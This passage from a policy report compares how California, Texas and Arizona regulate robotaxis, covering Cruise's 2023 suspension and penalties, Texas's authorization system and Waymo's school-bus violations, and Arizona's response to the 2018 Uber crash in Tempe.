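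The strongest evidence against a deliberate plan to hide the dragging from the DMV is that Cruise showed it to other agencies. It sent NHTSA the full video within hours. That afternoon it also showed the video, without technical trouble, to San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies, whose officials asked about the dragging. It would be odd for Cruise to hide the dragging from the DMV while sending the video to another regulator that was likely to pass it on. It is easier to believe that Cruise staff realized the DMV had missed the dragging and were willing to leave it uninformed.

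### A regulator that waits to be told

Under either account of the meeting, the DMV learned the most important fact about Cruise's most serious crash from another agency. The car was operating under Cruise's deployment permit, so the company did not have to report the crash to the DMV. The department relied on a briefing that Cruise gave as its standard practice, and did not ask for its own copy of the video until a week later.

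The CPUC was no better informed. A Cruise employee phoned one of the commission's analysts on 3 October and did not mention the dragging. He later said he had offered to show her the video and she had declined, but she swore that he had not. On 5 October the commission sent Cruise a formal request for information and gave it 14 days to reply. Cruise replied on the last day with the full video and a written summary that still left out the dragging.

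The city officials who understood what had happened on 3 October had no authority over robotaxi permits, and the two agencies with that authority did not grasp this despite hearing two briefings between them. The overlap between state and federal oversight did work, because NHTSA had its own copy of the video and talked to the DMV.

Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who followed California's first AV bill, thought Cruise's alleged silence was "far more serious" than the car's behavior. In Route Fifty's *California suspends Cruise robotaxis, and questions mount*, he argued that before a crash the public can judge these systems only by whether it trusts the companies that run them, because only they have the data and the engineers. Any regulator without its own technical staff, new or old, would depend on the companies in the same way to judge the software. The DMV depended less on Cruise's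 expertise to judge this crash, because nine cameras had recorded it and a copy of a 45-second file was enough to see it clearly.

### The suspension

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless testing and deployment permits with immediate effect. This was 75 days after the CPUC's vote, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after the department received the full video. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds, among them that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no set end date and would stay in force even if Cruise asked for a hearing. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

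The commission announced its own suspension later the same day. It told CalMatters that it had decided separately, although Cruise's passenger authority depended on its DMV permits. The commission went further than the DMV by also stopping Cruise from carrying passengers with a safety driver.

Cruise then paused its driverless cars in every city and recalled 950 driving systems to stop them pulling over after this kind of collision. It never got its driverless permits back. General Motors eventually stopped funding it, and the robotaxi service closed. The suspension was only one cause of the closure, but it harmed Cruise more than a fine would have.

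The department acted quickly once it had the video, but it had been much slower to act on the blocked streets and fire trucks, which the city had been documenting since the previous year.

### Who punished the misreporting

The penalties came later, most of them from the federal government.

| Date | Agency | Action | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended driverless permits | None |
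| 24 October 2023 | CPUC | Suspended passenger service | None |
| 20 June 2024 | CPUC | Approved a settlement over withheld information | $112,500 |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | Signed a consent order over incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| 14 November 2024 | U.S. Department of Justice | Settled a criminal charge over a false report | $500,000 |

The DMV was the first agency to act, and it cited misrepresentation as one of its grounds for suspending Cruise, but the 2018 rules did not let it impose fines. In December 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments about the crash. Cruise offered $75,000 in January and later raised its offer to the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, according to Claims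 Journal (2024). The CPUC imposed the first fine eight and a half months after the crash. Cruise's permit to carry passengers stayed suspended, with no date for its return, NBC Bay Area reported.

The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). Its judge had instead told Cruise to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to its settlement papers. The commission therefore relied on Cruise's own lawyers for much of its information about what happened, even though it was punishing Cruise for withholding information.

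NHTSA had a stronger case because Cruise had left the dragging out of its written reports. A standing federal order requires AV companies to report certain crashes within a day and again on the tenth day, describing what happened before, during and after. Cruise filed both reports on time but didn't mention the dragging in a report until 3 November. NHTSA's *Consent Order* imposed two years of supervision as well as the penalty. Every 90 days Cruise had to report its mileage by zip code, its software changes, its known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge its own safety. California had nothing like this at the time.

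The criminal case concerned the same reports. Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Shepardson (2024), in *GM self-driving unit Cruise admits to submitting false report*, dates the settlement to 14 November. The settlement lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms within three years.

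This is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding that intent was not established. Part of the explanation is that the charge covered a written report, while the dispute with the DMV was about a video call. Quinn Emanuel had also found that Cruise left the federal reports mainly to a paralegal, with little supervision from Cruise's lawyers. A company may also admit more in a settlement than prosecutors could prove at trial. Even so, the admission is a reason to be cautious about the findings of the company's own inquiry that were more favorable to Cruise.

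Federal agencies collected about 95% of the $2.1 million in government penalties. According to SFist, Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million in a private settlement, almost four times the total penalties.

### Pony.ai and the meaning of "revoke"

The California State Assembly's June 2026 briefing listed only two DMV actions against AV companies since the state first allowed testing. One was the Cruise suspension. The other involved Pony.ai, which tested in California and now operates in China. In October 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign. NHTSA traced the crash to tiny rounding errors that caused the software to register a false mismatch in the car's location data. The driving system shut itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately, and the federal recall covered just three vehicles.

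The briefing's count is too low by its own evidence, though it would have been correct as a count of companies. It describes the DMV acting against Pony.ai twice, first after the crash and then over the company's test drivers, before restoring its permit at the end of the year. With the one action against Cruise, that makes three.

The briefing also uses "suspend" and "revoke" interchangeably. It says the DMV revoked Cruise's permit, but the DMV's order states that the permit "is hereby suspended" until Cruise shows that it has fixed the problem. For Pony.ai, the briefing quotes a research report saying the DMV "swiftly revoked" the permit, then describes a later action as the company being "suspended again," so the first action was probably a suspension too. The regulations list suspension and revocation as separate options. A suspended company keeps its permit but has to satisfy the department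 before using it again, while a company whose permit is revoked loses it. For Cruise, the practical result was much the same as a revocation.

The DMV acted against only two companies, though as many as 58 held test permits at once. Careful driving cannot fully explain this, because San Francisco logged hundreds of incidents. Part of the reason must be that the DMV's rules required companies to report so little. The rest is probably that its formal powers were too drastic to use on a car blocking a bus lane. The DMV had written those rules itself in 2018, so it could have proposed milder powers at any time.

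### Restrictions and notices

The rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 introduced graduated enforcement. The department can now cut the number of cars a company runs in an area, shrink its operational design domain, shorten its hours, limit the speeds and weather in which it operates, or require a person in the vehicle. To get a restriction lifted, the company has to submit data showing that it has fixed the problem. The department can also act against a company for failing to answer a request for information, a power that would have been useful in the Cruise case in October 2023.

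These powers let the DMV impose the kind of restrictions it obtained by agreement in August 2023. Its order keeping Waymo off the freeways in November 2026 is one such restriction, based on road type.

The other new tool came from the Legislature. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, addresses how police can ticket a car that has no driver. An officer can now issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" that records the alleged violation, the license plate, the time and place, and confirmation that the car was driving itself. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. The DMV can ask for the car's video and its speed and braking data.

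The DMV's announcement described this as letting police "cite" AV companies, but that overstates the power, because the notice carries no stated penalty. A human driver who runs a red light gets a fine and, after enough violations, loses their license. Assembly staff could not tell what, if anything, the DMV would do with a notice. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and it is unclear how an officer could check that the notice had arrived. Three years after the dispute over Cruise's video, the DMV still depends on companies to hand over evidence of their own violations.

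The start date for the notices is not entirely clear. The Assembly's briefing gives 1 January 2026 for the notices and 1 July 2026 for a separate duty to staff an emergency phone line. But the DMV did not adopt its rules for the notices until 28 April, and it said some provisions would take effect at once and others over the following months. Police may have had the legal power to issue the notices well before the DMV had a working process for receiving them.

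### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 is a good test of the old powers because they were still in force. In answer to questions from the CPUC, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between them.

Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began arriving faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

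The total exaggerates the problem somewhat, since it includes cars caught in ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, so people had to clear at most 63 by hand. But even a two-minute stop can seriously delay a fire truck. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

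The DMV could still only suspend or revoke a permit. If it had suspended Waymo's that evening, it would have ordered hundreds of cars off the road when the problem was that some of them could not move. A later suspension would have shut down a service carrying more than a million passengers a month over a fault that Waymo was already correcting. As of June 2026, the Assembly's briefing listed no DMV action against Waymo over the blackout.

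The new rules would have helped, but only partly. City emergency officials can now order a company to clear an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. An order in the early afternoon, while the cars were still coping, would probably have emptied the blacked-out streets. An order at 5:30 p.m. would have done less, because the stuck cars were already waiting for the overloaded staff who would have had to move them. Companies must also answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, but that duty began in July 2026, almost two years after the Legislature passed it and six months after the blackout, too late to help the dispatchers.

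The DMV's power to limit fleet sizes comes closest to addressing the cause, which was too many cars for the number of people available to help them. The DMV could now cap the number of Waymo cars in the city until the company proved that its remote staff could cope with another blackout. To set a sensible cap, it would need to know how often the cars stop and for how long. Since April 2026 it has been able to require companies to report some of this. The CPUC obtained the figure of 1,593 because it had defined a "stoppage event" in 2024 and asked Waymo for the total. Waymo at first claimed that the number was confidential, then released it voluntarily while reserving the right to keep such figures secret in future.

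## Texas: from no permit to a motor vehicle department authorization

While California spent years writing permit rules, Texas required no AV permit. Under its 2017 statute, Senate Bill 2205, an AV could drive on any public road, with or without a person inside, if it met five conditions. It had to be capable of obeying traffic law, carry a recording device, comply with federal safety standards, have an ordinary registration and title, and carry the same insurance as any other car. No agency had to review the driving system first. The Texas Legislature also barred cities and state agencies from making their own AV rules.

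According to the House Research Organization's *Specifying requirements for the operation of autonomous vehicles* (2017), the Senate passed the bill 31 to 0, General Motors and Waymo testified for it in the House committee, and nobody testified against it. Some critics thought five conditions were too many. Others wanted higher insurance limits, in case a small firm that retrofitted cars could not pay for the damage those cars did.

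Supporters replied that an AV could do no more damage than a human driver. This is true of a single car, but a company's cars usually run the same software, so one fault can appear in hundreds of them at once. Something like this happened around Austin's school buses eight years later.

Without a permit requirement, Texas also had no public count of driverless cars. The state published its first official figures in May 2026, when Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported that Tesla had 42 vehicles on the new register and Waymo had 577.

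### An AV law inside a trucking bill

The official record contains little explanation of why Texas changed its approach. Senate Bill 2807 began as a trucking bill. The statement of purpose in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) is only about letting trucking companies require equipment such as lane-departure warnings without turning their contractors into employees. The House added the AV provisions by amendment at its last stage of considering the bill, which it passed 96 to 42 on 28 May 2025. The Senate accepted the change two days later.

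A separate Senate bill that year contained the same provisions as SB 2807, and a state task force had been working on the subject since at least 2024. Meeting notes from TxDOT (2024), the state transport department, list the main topics of its licensing subcommittee as whether passenger AV services should hold ride-hailing licenses and which agency should be responsible for what. SB 2807 settled both questions, so the provisions most likely came from the task force's work. The school bus incidents began after the bill passed, so they cannot have prompted it.

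The Texas Legislature decided that a company selling robotaxi rides through an app is a ride-hailing company, so it needs a permit from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. Texas, like California, therefore divides oversight of robotaxis between two generalist agencies. Some ride-hailing rules don't apply, however. Robotaxis are exempt from the four-door requirement, which Tesla's two-door Cybercab could not have met, and companies using AVs are exempt from a section on an accessibility pilot program.

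Texas gave the main responsibility for overseeing autonomous vehicles to its Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). State agencies may now regulate these vehicles as long as they do not discriminate against them, but cities still may not.

### Six statements and a signature

A company needs TxDMV's authorization only to carry passengers or goods commercially with no human driver in the vehicle. Private owners do not need it, and neither does a company that keeps a safety driver in the vehicle. A remote operator does not count as a driver.

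The company first gives the Department of Public Safety (DPS), the state police agency, a plan for emergency crews. The plan explains how to reach the company's support staff, how to move and tow the car, and how to tell whether it is driving itself. The company then applies online through the system that trucking firms use for their credentials. It enters its contact details and each vehicle's identification number, year, make and model, and signs a statement that every vehicle:

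1. can obey Texas traffic and motor vehicle law;
2. has a recording device;
3. has a driving system that complies with federal law, including safety standards;
4. can reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop, if the system fails;
5. has a Texas registration and title;
6. carries the insurance, or self-insurance, that the law requires.

Only the fourth condition is new. The other five repeat the 2017 conditions, but the company must now certify that they are met. It must also certify that DPS has its plan, though the act does not require DPS to approve the plan.

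There is no fee. If the application is complete, TxDMV "shall approve" it, so the department has no discretion to refuse a company it distrusts. The authorization never expires. The holder must report material changes within 30 days and can add cars through its online account. Operating commercially without an authorization is a misdemeanor, and each day is a separate offense.

### What the department does not check

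TxDMV does not test the cars, read a safety case or ask where they will drive. The fourth statement depends on the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), but the company does not have to describe that domain to TxDMV.

Dallas and Austin asked for additional requirements, according to TxDMV's *Adoption of New Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025). Dallas wanted companies to submit their crash history. Austin wanted notice when a company changed its operational design domain, raised its cars' speed or removed the driver controls. It also asked for crash reports, a sticker on each car and training for emergency crews. TxDMV replied that the statute gave it no authority to require any of these. In response to Austin, it did clarify that adding a car counts as a material change. Torc, Lyft, Stack AV and two industry associations supported the rules.

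The governor's office also reviewed the draft, because application requirements can keep companies out of a market. Gunnels (2025), in *Proposed Title 43 Texas Administrative Code Sections 220.23, 220.26, and 220.30*, approved the draft on the office's behalf and called the signature a "minimal burden to applicants."

Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, shows how much the system relies on that signature. Tesla began offering Cybercab rides in Austin in early September 2026. A day later, according to ABC13 Houston's *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the cars complied with federal rules. The third statement covers that compliance, but TxDMV had no independent way to check it. NHTSA had not approved the design in advance either, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles under the federal system.

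The investigation is not a finding against Tesla, and it did not slow registrations. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, reports that Tesla registered a record 285 Cybercabs in one day in late November, though riders had spotted only 518 of the 1,107 on the road.

### A year from vote to enforcement

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 May 2025 | Legislature passes SB 2807 |
| 1 September 2025 | Act takes effect |
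| September 2025 | TxDMV adopts its rules |
| 27 February 2026 | Final rules take effect |
| 21 April 2026 | TxDMV announces the application system |
| 28 May 2026 | Companies must hold an authorization |

Texas took two days less than a year, half the time California needed for its first testing rules. It had much less to write because the Legislature had already decided what the application must contain and TxDMV borrowed the form from its trucking programs. According to the trade site EVMagz, Tesla was on the list of authorized companies on 28 May, the day the requirement began.

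### From a complaint to a suspension

Enforcement usually must start with a complaint, because TxDMV receives no regular safety data. Since 28 May, anyone can file a complaint online, and police can also submit one through a TxDMV team that assists them. The department's Enforcement Division reviews the complaints.

The complaint must concern a risk of "serious bodily injury", which Texas law defines as an injury that creates a substantial risk of death, or that causes death, serious permanent disfigurement or the long-term loss of a bodily function. TxDMV told police in its *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) that it may act only if a vehicle's operation "could result" in such an injury. The statute is stricter, requiring TxDMV to determine that the vehicle is not in "safe operational condition" and that its operation has caused serious bodily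 injury or is "likely" to. A robotaxi that stalls in a bus lane or scrapes a parked car will not normally meet that standard.

For lesser violations, police can ticket the company that holds the authorization. This is an advantage over California, where the new notices to AV companies carry no stated penalty.

If a case meets the threshold, TxDMV sends the company a notice with its evidence, the action it intends to take and a "reasonable period" to fix the problem. The company can end the matter by fixing the problem and certifying that it has done so, with an explanation. Otherwise TxDMV issues a decision to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorization. The power to restrict allows some graduated enforcement, which California's DMV did not have until April 2026.

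The company has ten days after the decision to ask TxDMV to review it, and TxDMV then has ten days to answer. If the company does not ask, the decision becomes final on the eleventh day. A company could therefore keep driving for up to 20 days after the decision, on top of the time it had to make repairs.

Once the decision is final, the company has another ten days to request a hearing. TxDMV has ten days to pass that request to the State Office of Administrative Hearings, which must hold the hearing within 60 days of the final decision. If the office misses that deadline, the company automatically gets its authorization back, however dangerous the cars may be. On its website, TxDMV counts the 60 days from its own request for a hearing, which would be later. The statute takes precedence, so staff who relied on the website could accidentally let a suspension lapse.

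TxDMV also reads the statute as letting it regulate each vehicle individually, which works better for a truck with bad brakes than for a software fault shared by a whole fleet. The agency could presumably list the whole fleet in one notice, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### When Texas can suspend at once

TxDMV can suspend, revoke or cancel an authorization without notice only if the company fails to update its documents within 30 days of a material change or fails to supply a current document on request. It must lift the suspension promptly once it receives the document.

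Dallas asked for a way to stop unsafe cars quickly. In response, TxDMV pointed to its power to ask a company for an updated statement when it suspects a safety problem, and to suspend the company if it doesn't provide one within five calendar days. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, wanted ten business days, but TxDMV kept the shorter limit.

The request does put some pressure on a company, because its lawyers may hesitate to certify again that the cars can obey traffic law after seeing video of them breaking it. If they do certify it, TxDMV has to use the slower procedure. California's DMV could ground Cruise's driverless cars immediately, whereas in Texas Cruise would first have had a chance to correct its software and certify the repair.

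### Austin's school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading children. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to an August software release. The cars had instructions not to hold up buses, and after the update the software sometimes treated waiting as holding one up.

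In October, Waymo identified why its cars were illegally passing school buses, and it updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Later that month the Austin school district wrote to Waymo, citing 19 documented incidents, and asked it to stop driving while buses pick up and drop off children. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed the update was enough. It then filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, with 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

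The software update did not solve the problem. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then asked a remote employee in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The employee wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Human drivers in Austin were not very cautious either, but a software update may not fix wrong answers from a company's staff.

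In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

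For most of this time, nobody in Texas could order Waymo to do anything. The school district had the evidence but could only make requests of the company. State law barred Austin from regulating autonomous vehicles, and TxDMV's powers did not begin until 28 May. Police wrote tickets, and NHTSA did more than anyone else, but the recall it obtained was for a repair that Waymo had already installed.

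A Waymo car tried to enter a Houston carpool lane the wrong way in March, and another drove into flood water in April (ABC13 Houston, *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Waymo limited its cars' operation in bad weather as an interim measure under a NHTSA recall. In Austin, a Waymo car briefly blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting (Fox 26 Houston, *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles*, 2026). In July, NHTSA warned robotaxi companies about obstructing emergency crews and wanted changes by the end of the month (KLVI, *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies*, 2026).

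### No public action so far

TxDMV does not appear to have suspended, restricted or revoked any AV authorization. In October 2026, its program page listed no enforcement action, and there are no news reports of one.

This is weak evidence about how well the system works. If Waymo is right about its citations, the best-documented danger in Texas may have ended two months before TxDMV could act on it. TxDMV may also have sent notices that companies answered by fixing their cars, a success that might never become public. Without the number of complaints and notices, it is impossible to tell whether TxDMV has quietly succeeded or done nothing.

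The school bus cases also show how hard the threshold could be to meet. Passing a bus while children are boarding is dangerous, but Waymo's cars did it at least 20 times in Austin without hitting anyone. A company could argue that serious injury was possible each time but never "likely". TxDMV could answer that repeating the same violation makes an injury likely eventually. I am not sure how a hearing judge would rule.

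### Whether the light gate is enough

The case for the Texas system is better than it first looks. A company can tell in advance from the six statements whether it will get an authorization, and it avoids waits like the 198 days Waymo spent on its last request to California's utilities commission. A stricter entry check might not have prevented Waymo's school bus fault, which came from a routine software update long after any permit review would have ended. California's two permits also did not prevent Waymo's problems during the San Francisco blackout.

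This argument works only if someone monitors the cars after authorization, and Texas has little way to do that. Waymo's own monitoring found the first school bus incident on 22 September 2025, and police never wrote a ticket for it. SB 2807 would still not require Waymo to report such an event to TxDMV. NHTSA's standing order on crash reports does not apply either, because there was no crash. Texas therefore relies on the company's own statements when it grants authorization, and afterward mostly on complaints from the public.

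TxDMV has tried to add expertise through an advisory committee, which first met on 29 June 2026. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicle Regulation Advisory Committee Board Meeting* (2026), at least ten of the 19 members at the roll call worked for companies developing or operating AVs, including Tesla. The rest included a university researcher, a state police officer and an assistant chief of the Austin school district's police. The members have knowledge that TxDMV needs, but the committee may advise only when asked, and many of its members have an interest in keeping the rules light.

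Replacing TxDMV with a specialist body would not solve this by itself. Under the same statute, a new commission would also have to approve every complete application, and it would have no more authority than TxDMV to demand crash histories. A simpler remedy is to let TxDMV require incident reports. Only the Legislature can grant that power, and its next regular session begins in January 2027.

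## Arizona, Ohio and Pennsylvania: committees and special units

Texas put its motor vehicle department in charge of autonomous vehicles (AVs) and added an advisory committee a year later. Arizona, Ohio and Pennsylvania brought in specialists much earlier, while most companies were still testing. Arizona's governor appointed a committee, Ohio's governor set up an office to deal with AV companies, and Pennsylvania's transport department formed a task force that wrote the department's testing guidance. The important difference is whether these specialists could refuse a company's requests or only advise someone who could.

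### Arizona's 42-minute meeting

Arizona's legislature considered autonomous vehicle bills in 2012 and 2013 but passed neither, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment in Arizona* (Abruzzo, 2025), a presentation by a state motor vehicle official. On 25 August 2015, Governor Doug Ducey signed Executive Order 2015-09, which allowed companies to test on public roads with or without a person in the car. The order's only requirement for the driving system was that someone, inside or outside the car, should direct its movement if necessary, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a later crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

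The order also created the Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee in the governor's office. Ducey chose members from the transport, public safety and insurance departments, his own office and the University of Arizona. Kevin Biesty, a member from the transport department, said they wanted to remove any regulation that could get in the way, according to Fronteras Desk's *Arizona Self-Driving Cars Oversight Committee Aims To Get Ahead Of Technology*.

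The committee first met on 15 August 2016, almost a year after the order. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee Minutes* (2016) show that the meeting lasted 42 minutes. Biesty went through the executive order, and the transport department's director gave a talk called "Autonomous Vehicles 101". Four members of the public spoke, of whom two offered help, one offered a briefing on Google and one worried about hackers. The members agreed to meet again in October and perhaps visit a Google site. They made no decision about any company or safety rule.

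Nobody took minutes at the October meeting, according to ABC15's *Governor's Office* (2018), so there is no record of who attended. The governor's office said the members had reviewed new federal guidelines. The committee did not formally meet in 2017 or early 2018. The transport department said members kept talking informally, and the governor's office said its own staff and the two departments advised Ducey throughout.

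When ABC15 asked about the lack of meetings, the governor's office replied that the committee had "fulfilled that purpose" of advising on how to advance testing. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog told the station, "I have no idea what they were supposed to be doing." The office's reading of the order is fair, because Ducey had not asked the committee to oversee anyone, despite its name.

Meanwhile the transport department was advertising the lack of rules. In a December 2016 news release about Uber's arrival, it told companies that "no special permits or licensing" were required (quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Arizona Issues New Rules On Testing Self-Driving Cars*).

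### The crash in Tempe

Ducey updated the rules on 1 March 2018 with Executive Order 2018-04. A company testing with nobody in the car now had to send the transport department a written statement within 60 days of starting. In it, the company acknowledged that its vehicles met federal standards or had an exemption, could stop safely if the system failed, and were registered and insured. The department had no process for checking any of this. A company that kept a person in the car did not have to send anything.

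At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test vehicles, a modified Volvo with an operator on board, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk.

The driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had not designed the system to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

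The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases so that the human operator could act. After that second, avoiding the crash still required harder braking than Uber's design allowed, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

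Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented Herzberg's death, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because both companies thought the two systems would interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its system active. In the simulations, the car avoided her 17 times and hit her at under 10 miles per hour the other three.

On 26 March, eight days after the crash, Ducey directed the transport department to suspend Uber's testing. The oversight committee had not formally met for 17 months and had no recorded part in the decision.

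The governor's office defended its rules to ABC15, saying that the 2015 order had required an operator behind the wheel of every AV and that Uber's car had one. The NTSB read the order as allowing the operator to be outside the car. The defense would be weak even if the governor's office were right, because the operator was the system's most obvious failure. She looked down towards her phone for about a third of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads.

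### What the investigators wanted from Arizona

In its November 2019 report, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Two further factors were Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing."

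The NTSB made two recommendations to the state:

1. Require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for managing the risk of crashes and of inattentive operators (H-19-49).
2. Set up a group of experts to evaluate each application before the state grants a permit (H-19-50).

Each recommendation would be much weaker alone. An application would have given Arizona a reason to ask how Uber kept its operators attentive. An honest answer would have been that Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely looked at footage from the camera pointed at them. But someone at the state would have needed to know that this was dangerous, and nobody at the transport department had the job of judging such things. An existing committee that included a university engineer could have done that job.

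Closer oversight might not have saved Herzberg. Uber was also testing in Pittsburgh, where Pennsylvania had no testing guidance yet, and the same car with the same operator could have crashed there. Arizona's response to the crash is more open to criticism. In November 2019, 20 months later, any other company could still test in the state exactly as Uber had. NTSB board member Jennifer Homendy called the lack of regulation "a major failing" by both the federal government and Arizona, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

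### Arizona's law since 2021

Arizona has not adopted either recommendation. In a March 2023 letter to federal truck regulators, NTSB (2023) listed both as open and awaiting a response. A later NTSB summary, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, gives closing dates for the Tempe recommendations to Uber and to the motor vehicle administrators' association, but not for those to Arizona.

Ducey ordered the creation of an Institute for Automated Mobility in October 2018 to do research and suggest policy. In 2021 the legislature passed HB 2813, which wrote most of the 2018 order into law. The Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles* lets a company run driverless cars once it has filed a written statement and a plan explaining to police how to deal with them. The transport department can issue an immediate cease-and-desist letter if either document is missing. Testing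 with a licensed driver in the car still requires no filing.

The 2021 law also makes it hard for the department to adopt the NTSB's recommendations without the legislature. The transport and public safety departments are the only state agencies that may enforce the AV law, and neither may make rules that are "unreasonable or unduly burdensome", according to FindLaw's *§ 28-9706. Autonomous vehicles; fees prohibited; exceptions; enforcement* (2025). A company could argue that this limit bars the department from requiring expert review of every test plan. Cities and counties may not impose any requirements of their own.

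If a car seems dangerous, the department must follow the steps in Justia's *28-9708. Enforcement* (2025). It can ask the company for information, and if it concludes that the car is "not in safe mechanical condition" and endangers people, it can send a notice of intent to suspend the car's registration or restrict its operation. The company then has a set time to certify that it has fixed the problem, and ten days to request a hearing. The suspension takes effect if the company does not certify in time or the department finds the certification untrue. The department must lift the suspension as soon as it receives a later certification.

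With a few exceptions, such as missing documents, the department can restrict an AV for safety reasons only after it investigates, gives notice and lets the company certify a repair. In 2018 Ducey had Uber's testing stopped within eight days of a death. If the same crash happened now, the department would have to complete those steps first. A governor might find another legal route or put pressure on the company, but the department itself has less power to act quickly than it used after the 2018 crash, which exposed its weakness.

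The word "mechanical" is another problem, because a car that misreads a pedestrian may have working brakes and steering. The section also lets a company correct a fault by making "adjustments" to the driving system, which suggests that legislators had software in mind too, though a company could still contest that reading.

In November 2026, after California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, the company stopped using freeways everywhere in the United States, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Phoenix was one of the five areas affected. The California agency's order took Waymo's robotaxis off Arizona's freeways only because the company chose to apply it there.

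### Who oversees AVs in Arizona now

The Arizona Department of Transportation, through its Motor Vehicle Division, is the state's main overseer of autonomous vehicles. Its *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* lists one contact for questions about them, a stakeholder relations manager.

The oversight committee became the Connected and Automated Vehicle Team, an informal group that usually talks once a month. It has no fixed membership, and attendance is optional. Phoenix New Times' *Phoenix may get Tesla robotaxis an expert calls 'completely defective'* quotes a department spokesman as saying that the team shares information and "doesn't make decisions on applications". The team planned to discuss Tesla's robotaxi application with the company in a closed meeting on 8 August 2025.

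The current group may still be more useful than the old committee, because it talks every month and the committee met twice. But the committee had named members and, for one meeting, public minutes. Outsiders now cannot find out what the state's experts told the department about Tesla.

Arizona does not require regular safety reports from companies either. Reporters who wanted to know how AVs were performing had to use the federal crash database, where Waymo accounted for 337 of Arizona's 403 reports on fully automated systems between 2021 and May 2025. Most of those crashes happened when a human driver hit a Waymo car. In a presentation a few months later, Abruzzo called data collection "vital" and mentioned that Arizona might write reporting requirements into law.

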